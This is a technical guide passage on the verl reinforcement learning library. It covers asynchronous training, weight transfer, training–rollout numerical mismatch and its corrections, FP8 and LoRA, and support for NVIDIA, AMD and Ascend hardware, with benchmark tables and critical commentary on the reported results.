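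vLLM (2026) describes a similar approach, in which training GPUs send shards directly to the inference GPUs that need them. It moved Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, in 7.53 seconds. That is roughly 2 TB of weights, more than four times as much as in verl's 235B test, in a third of the time. The comparison flatters the newer method, because the Kimi K2 run had 384 H100s and the verl test 128 H20s. The example code is also for SkyRL, another reinforcement learning library, and not for verl.

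Point-to-point transfer isn't always faster than broadcast. Moonshot AI's checkpoint-engine, a separate library that verl's asynchronous trainer drew on, took 6.22 seconds to update Qwen3-235B on eight H800s by broadcast and 7.10 seconds by point-to-point transfer. When point-to-point transfer is faster, the gain probably comes from having many senders, which a well-organised broadcast can also use.

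Transfer time hardly matters for medium-sized models. Even if the 30B model's 4.38-second transfer happened in every 283-second step of the guide's asynchronous run, it would take less than 2% of the time.

### Waiting for the longest response

In synchronous training, the actor finishes every response before training begins, and training finishes before the next rollout. All responses then come from the latest weights, as standard on-policy algorithms assume. The drawback is that training has to wait for the longest responses. At 50 tokens per second, a 20,000-token response takes 400 seconds, no matter how many GPUs are handling the others. verl's *Recipe* for the one-step-off trainer describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Rollout took about 70% of the time, and adding GPUs didn't shorten the rollout.

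One-step-off-policy training runs generation and training on separate GPUs and overlaps them. While the trainer works on one batch, the rollout engine generates the next with slightly older weights. The verl project reports a gain of 20% to 40%. The gain is limited because training on a batch still can't start until its longest response is finished.

Fully asynchronous training, which the search team at the Chinese company Meituan contributed in November 2025, drops the fixed batches. The rollout side puts each sample into a queue as soon as it is ready, and the trainer starts an update when the queue holds enough of them. After a set number of updates, the trainer sends out new weights. Between two such transfers, the rollout side may generate at most

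$$(1+s)\,B - r$$

samples, where $B$ is the number the trainer uses in that period, $s$ is the staleness threshold and $r$ is the number of samples left over from before. In Meituan's main experiment $B$ was 512 and $s$ was 0.5. With 100 samples left over, the rollout side could generate up to 668 more. A threshold of 0 allows no leftovers, and a threshold of 1 behaves much like one-step-off training if generation is fast enough.

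With partial rollout enabled, the engine pauses unfinished responses during a weight transfer, loads the new weights and continues, so the beginning and end of one response can come from different versions of the actor. The trainer therefore uses the token probabilities that the rollout engine recorded during generation, whereas the synchronous trainer recomputes them.

### What asynchronous training gains

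verl compares synchronous training on shared GPUs with fully asynchronous training on the same total number of H20s. The first four rows below cover 400 steps of mathematics training, tested on AIME 2024, and the last covers 200 steps of training with tools, tested on AIME 2025. (The AIME is a competition for American high-school students.)

| Model | GPUs | Synchronous | Asynchronous | Speedup | Final accuracy, sync / async |
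|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32 | 89 h 5 min | 33 h 26 min | 2.66x | 24.5% / 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64 | 41 h 32 min | 21 h 40 min | 1.92x | 23.3% / 34.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 128 | 40 h 48 min | 17 h 22 min | 2.35x | 29.6% / 30.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 59 h 39 min | 34 h 41 min | 1.72x | 32.1% / 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with tools | 32 | 22 h 28 min | 14 h 4 min | 1.60x | 20.6% / 20.4% |

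The long tail is visible in the synchronous runs, where going from 64 to 128 GPUs saved only 44 minutes out of more than 41 hours. An asynchronous run on 64 GPUs finished in about half the time of a synchronous run on 128. The 30B model gained less. The developers attribute this partly to its shorter response limit of 8,000 tokens and partly to a poor split of the GPUs, with 96 for rollout and 32 for training.

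Overlap accounts for only part of the speedup. In the synchronous run on 128 GPUs, recomputing the token probabilities took 54 of the 356 seconds in a step. Skipping the recomputation alone would make the run almost 1.2 times as fast, and a synchronous trainer could in principle skip it too, if it used the rollout engine's slightly different probabilities instead.

Stale weights should make training less effective, since the trainer learns from responses that the current actor might no longer give. The developers tested several staleness thresholds on 128 GPUs. With a threshold of 0, streaming alone cut the running time from 40 h 48 min to 25 h 53 min. Allowing stale samples reduced it further, and most of that reduction came at a threshold of 0.1, which took 19 h 59 min, while 0.3 and 0.5 both took a little over 17 hours.

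Final accuracy was 26.0%, 29.8%, 28.7% and 30.9% as the threshold rose, so raising it did not visibly reduce accuracy. But these are single runs on a test of 30 problems, and the synchronous run alone fell from a best score of 35.7% to 29.6% by the end. With that much noise, a real loss of two or three points could easily go undetected. The developers also saw response lengths become unstable late in training and recommend keeping the threshold below 1.

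### Lending the trainer's GPUs to the rollout

When training and rollout run on separate GPUs, the GPUs have to be divided between them. verl's *Dynamic Resource Scheduling for Fully-Async Training*, from July 2026, shows that either side can be given too many, using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 32 H20s. With 16 GPUs for each side, the queue of rollout samples was nearly always empty and the trainer had to wait. With eight for training and 24 for rollout, the queue was full and the rollout GPUs were idle.

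verl's answer is to put extra rollout engines on the trainer's GPUs and wake them when samples run short. Before training resumes, the scheduler stops sending them requests, moves their unfinished responses to the dedicated rollout GPUs, and frees their memory. If the queue already holds enough samples, they stay asleep and verl doesn't send them the new weights. By default, the scheduler wakes them only when it expects to save more time than the last few switches took.

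This cut training time by 17.5% compared with the even split and by 15.3% compared with the 8–24 split, and the reward curves closely overlapped. The developers tried only these two fixed splits. One between them, such as 12–20, may be faster, so the saving over the best fixed split could be smaller.

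## Numerical mismatch, LoRA and hardware support

After a weight transfer, the training and rollout engines hold the same model but assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. In some runs, this training–rollout mismatch makes training collapse.

### Why identical weights give different probabilities

A GPU rounds the result of every floating-point operation, so the order of operations can change the final result. In BF16, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two ones first gives 256 + 2 = 258. GPUs usually keep running sums in a more precise format, which reduces these errors but doesn't remove them.

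The two engines add numbers in different orders for several reasons. vLLM and SGLang use kernels (GPU programs) tuned for generation, while a training engine needs kernels that also support the backward pass. Even the same kernel may divide its work differently when the batch size changes. Zhang, Ding and colleagues point to tensor parallelism as another cause, because a model split into eight parts combines its partial results in a different order from one split into two. verl users often choose different splits for the two engines.

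Numerical mismatch is worse in MoE models because a tiny rounding difference can change which of two closely ranked experts the router picks. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared the raw scores that the training and inference engines computed for the same tokens. In a dense model, the differences were about what BF16 rounding would produce. An MoE model had the same small differences plus a long tail of large ones, and the tail grew with the number of layers at which the engines chose different experts.

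The difference is small on average but large for some tokens. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports tokens whose log-probabilities differed by nearly 1.0 in a 1.7-billion-parameter dense model, which means one engine assigned the token about 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

On-policy algorithms assume that the policy being updated also generated the responses. Here, the rollout engine's probabilities determined which tokens appeared, while the training engine computes gradients from its own. The training is then slightly off-policy, even if the weights are perfectly fresh. (Asynchronous training adds stale weights on top of this.)

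Small gaps can compound over a long response. The ratio between the probabilities that the two engines give a whole response is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{rollout}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = \exp\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t\right)$$

where $a_t$ is the token at position $t$, $s_t$ is the text before it and $\delta_t$ is the gap in log-probability. If every gap is 0.001 in the same direction, 1,000 tokens give a ratio of $e^1$, or about 2.7, and 20,000 tokens give about 485 million. If the gaps are equally large but random in sign, they mostly cancel, and the typical ratio after 1,000 tokens is only about 1.03. A small consistent bias can therefore do more damage than larger random noise.

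### Removing the mismatch with VeXact

VeXact, which the verl project released in May 2026, is a rollout engine built to produce exactly the same probabilities as the training engine. Both engines run the same Hugging Face-based model code and kernels. The kernels are batch-invariant, meaning they divide the work and add up the results in the same order however many sequences the GPU is processing.

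Zhong and colleagues used VeXact to measure how much the mismatch alone harms training. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on 64 H100s with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that takes one update per batch, and changed only the rollout engine. With vLLM, the run improved at first but deteriorated after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its AIME 2024 score from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the training reward reached 0.753 and the AIME score 0.534.

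In GRPO training of Qwen3-1.7B, VeXact kept the training reward around 0.93. The reward in an uncorrected vLLM run fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed to nearly zero after about 1,665 steps. Training with VeXact was also stable with two other random seeds and with a small Llama model. These results are good evidence that the mismatch can cause a collapse, at least in mathematics training, the only kind tested.

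VeXact is less flexible than vLLM. According to verl's *VeXact* page, most dense models should work without changes, but not those with operations that differ between training and generation, such as linear attention. MoE models need the VeOmni training engine and a patch for their expert layers.

Matched kernels are also slower, because the GPU can no longer use the fastest method for each batch size. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026), which matches vLLM to Megatron-LM in the SkyRL library, added 25% overhead when training Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on eight H100s. VeXact's overhead may be quite different.

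Matching the engines is also separate from making a run repeatable. Hu, Huang and colleagues explain in *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* that, by default, two verl runs with identical settings can produce different reward curves. Their full-determinism setting removes that variation, but the same mismatch between engines can still occur in every run.

### Correcting the loss

A cheaper approach is to keep the fast rollout engine and adjust how much each token counts. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, proposed truncated importance sampling (TIS) for this purpose. It multiplies each token's loss by

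$$w_t = \min\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{rollout}}(a_t\mid s_t)},\ C\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability that the training engine computes before the update and $C$ is a cap. If the rollout engine gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the training engine gives it 0.15, the token counts 1.5 times. With 0.01 and 0.05 the weight would be 5, but verl's default cap reduces it to 2. Li, in *Rollout Correction*, lists 1.5 to 5 as the usual range for the cap.

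Without a cap, a few tokens could dominate the update. In an MoE model that Yu and colleagues tested, the researchers' upper bound on gradient noise rose more than twentyfold with exact weights. The cap limits this noise but leaves some of the mismatch uncorrected.

Weighting each token separately also ignores the effect of earlier tokens on the text that follows. One could multiply the ratios over the whole response instead, but the product becomes extreme in long responses. Li's *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* gives an example in which a ratio of 1.1 per token produces a product of about 2.6 after 10 tokens and 13,780 after 100. A rule that rejects responses with large products would therefore mostly discard long chains of reasoning. verl can use the geometric mean per token instead, which is 1.1 in both cases. Li's typical bounds for that mean are tight,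 at 0.999 to 1.001, and a steady log-probability gap of 0.001 would fall at the upper bound.

verl also has a bypass mode, which uses the rollout engine's recorded probabilities as $\pi_{\text{old}}$, as asynchronous training with partial rollout does. This makes a separate correction weight unnecessary in PPO. But in Zhong and colleagues' GRPO test, bypass mode on its own still let the reward fall to about 0.4. Their explanation is that the training engine improves the model under its own arithmetic, and the improvement doesn't always carry over to the engine that generates the text. In a small check on school math problems, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction after an update. With VeXact, none did.

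Corrections worked much better in combination. When Zhong and colleagues capped token weights at 2 and also rejected responses with too much accumulated mismatch, the reward curve closely followed VeXact's. This combination seems a sensible starting point for an ordinary run on vLLM or SGLang, although the work of generating the rejected responses is wasted and the best thresholds may differ between models.

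Yu and colleagues argue that a fixed cap mostly affects unlikely tokens, because the same numerical disturbance changes the ratio much more for them than for likely tokens. They propose a cap of $1+\lambda(1-p_t)$, where $p_t$ is the training engine's probability for the token. With $\lambda=1$, the cap is 1.9 for a token with probability 0.1 and 1.1 for one with probability 0.9. Among the methods they compared, this one had the highest average score over five mathematics benchmarks for each of the three MoE models.

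### Replaying the router's choices

Router replay deals with the large differences specific to MoE models by making the training engine reuse the experts chosen during generation. The remaining differences come from ordinary rounding, so replay can be combined with TIS.

The main drawback is the amount of extra data. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses eight experts in each of its 48 layers, so the routing record for each token contains 384 expert numbers. Even at one byte per number, a 20,000-token response adds 7.7 MB. Partial rollout makes these records harder to manage, and verl 0.8.0 included two fixes for handling them when a paused response resumes.

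The highlights of the 0.7 and 0.8.0 releases give no measurements of how much replay improves stability or slows training down.

### FP8 and other number formats

FP8 stores numbers in 8 bits, half as many as BF16, which saves memory and speeds up the arithmetic. verl can use it in two ways:

- FP8 rollout keeps training in BF16. The trainer converts the weights to FP8 each time it sends them to the rollout engine.
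- End-to-end FP8 also uses FP8 for the forward and backward passes in Megatron-LM, and for the optimizer state.

Converting numbers to 8 bits introduces more rounding, so verl gives each 128-by-128 block of weights its own scale. Routers, embeddings and the final output layer stay in BF16 by default.

verl's developers tested FP8 rollout on eight H100s by training Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO. Rollout was about 12% faster than with BF16, or up to 18% faster with a newer version of CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU software. Accuracy matched BF16 when they used TIS with a cap of 2, but dropped clearly without it. If rollout takes 70% of a step, an 18% faster rollout makes the whole step about 12% faster. For the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on 16 H100s, the rollout speedup was over 35%.

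End-to-end FP8 has less mismatch than FP8 rollout alone, since both engines use the same precision, but still more than BF16. In another test, the developers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B for 100 steps on eight H20s. All three runs used TIS:

| | BF16 | End-to-end FP8 | End-to-end FP8 with FP8 KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per step | 396 s | 376 s | 357 s |
| Generation time per step | 182 s | 164 s | 143 s |
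| Mismatch (KL divergence), last 20 steps | 0.00065 | 0.00131 | 0.00290 |
| AIME 2024 accuracy at the end | 23.9% | 22.5% | 22.0% |
| Peak training memory per GPU | 110 GB | 127 GB | 127 GB |

The accuracy differences are within the test's noise of two to three points. Steps were 10% shorter, a modest gain for roughly 4.5 times the mismatch. However, responses averaged only about 1,000 tokens, and an FP8 KV cache should help more with longer ones. Peak memory went up by 17 GB, even though verl promotes end-to-end FP8 partly as a way to save memory.

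As of November 2026, verl supports FP8 rollout with vLLM or SGLang, but only when Megatron-LM is the training backend. The developers ran their early tests with FSDP, which verl no longer supports for FP8 rollout.

verl 0.8.0 added training on Megatron-LM that prepares a model for 4-bit weights (NVFP4). Version 0.7 added FP16 training for MoE models on the same backend. FP16 takes up the same space as BF16 but has three more bits of precision, and Zhong and colleagues cite two papers that found it more stable for reinforcement learning. However, its range is much smaller, so very small gradients can round to zero.

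### Training only an adapter with LoRA

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W$, the model uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $r$ is the rank, $\alpha$ is a scaling factor, and $A$ and $B$ are the trainable matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 parameters. At rank 32, $A$ is 32 by 4,096 and $B$ is 4,096 by 32, which makes 262,144 parameters in total, or 1.6% of the full matrix.

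LoRA saves memory mostly because the frozen weights need no gradients or optimizer state. verl's *RL(HF) algorithms with LoRA Support* includes settings for training Qwen2.5-72B on eight 80 GB GPUs. Full training, at the common 18 bytes per parameter, would need 1.3 TB, twice the combined memory of those GPUs.

LoRA also changes the weight transfer. verl can merge the adapter into the base weights and send the complete model, or send only the adapter. For the matrix above, the merged weights take about 34 MB in BF16 and the adapter about 0.5 MB. Merging makes generation faster because the rollout engine has no extra matrices to multiply, but it makes the transfer slower. It can also lose precision, since rounding may erase a small change to a BF16 weight. The training engine still applies the adapter separately, so merging could add to the mismatch.

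The frozen base model can also serve as the reference policy. verl turns the adapter off only during the reference forward pass, which avoids keeping a second copy of the model (144 GB for Qwen2.5-72B). However, if a run starts from a previously trained adapter, its reference would be the original base model, without the earlier training.

The guide recommends a LoRA rank of at least 32 and a learning rate about ten times higher than for full training. It cites a user's tests in which LoRA came close to full training in speed and final performance, with rank 32 for a 0.5-billion-parameter model and rank 128 for a 32-billion-parameter model.

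In mid-2025, verl 0.4.1 supported LoRA only with FSDP and vLLM. Version 0.7 added LoRA support for Megatron-LM in January 2026 through Megatron-Bridge, which also converts the model's weights. In February, SGLang needed the adapter merged into the model's weights, but by June verl 0.8.0 let it load the adapter separately.

The largest example comes from Mind Lab, which used verl and Megatron-Bridge in December 2025 to train a trillion-parameter model with GRPO and LoRA on 64 H800s (*How We Build Trillion Parameter Reasoning RL with 10% GPUs*). LoRA was necessary because the GPUs have 5.1 TB of memory in total. That is enough for the 2 TB of BF16 weights, but full training would need about 18 TB, or at least 225 GPUs of the same size, before counting activations. verl's README gives the model size and GPU count, but no training speed or accuracy.

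### NVIDIA, AMD and Ascend

In late 2026, verl's main engines run on three families of chips:

| Chips | Training engines | Rollout engines | Installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | FSDP, Megatron-LM, VeOmni, TorchTitan, Automodel | vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM | Automatic for the most common engines; separate image for TensorRT-LLM |
| AMD Instinct | FSDP, Megatron-LM | vLLM, SGLang | AMD image |
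| Huawei Ascend | FSDP, VeOmni, TorchTitan, Megatron-LM through MindSpeed | vLLM, SGLang | Ascend images |

NVIDIA's GH200 and GB200 systems combine its GPUs with ARM processors instead of the usual x86 ones. Version 0.8.0 provided a separate image for GB200, but the automatic installation now uses the same commands for both processor types. According to verl, an ARM build of DeepEP, which sends tokens to their experts, isn't guaranteed to work across every arrangement of GB200 machines.

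On AMD hardware, verl supports both FSDP and Megatron-LM, as *Getting started with AMD ROCm*, by Lu, Kou and Yang, confirmed in May 2026. The README also lists Megatron-LM as supported, but the installation guide still lists it as a future addition. The guide's AMD paragraph is clearly old, because its build file installs vLLM 0.6.3 and the same guide rules out anything before 0.18.0.

Lu and colleagues still described SGLang support as unfinished. By September, Yang, Bing and colleagues had trained Qwen3-8B with SGLang and FSDP on eight MI350 GPUs (*veRL on AMD*, 2026). Its accuracy rose from 82% to about 95.5% on GSM8K and from 37% to about 83.5% on MATH, a harder set of problems. They also trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with vLLM and Megatron-LM.

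Yang and colleagues at AMD take a KL divergence of about 0.0001 in the SGLang run as a sign that the two engines agree. This is weak evidence, because if the trainer recomputed the old probabilities, as verl's synchronous trainer normally does, the figure compares the training engine with itself. Zhong and colleagues also found that this kind of measure stayed flat while a run was already deteriorating.

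The verl project's AMD image includes both vLLM and SGLang and supports the MI300 and MI350 series. AMD's *verl on ROCm installation* offers another image, with verl 0.7.1 and vLLM. Support for VeOmni on AMD is still only planned.

On Huawei's Ascend processors, FSDP runs through the same verl engine class as on NVIDIA GPUs. Megatron-LM is written for NVIDIA hardware, so verl runs it on Ascend through MindSpeed, Huawei's library for adapting it. Version 0.8.0 added an engine based on MindSpeed-LLM, Huawei's library for training language models. It also added rollout in MXFP8, an 8-bit format, on the Ascend 950. In April 2026, FSDP was the only engine listed with a critic for Ascend, which narrowed the choice for PPO.
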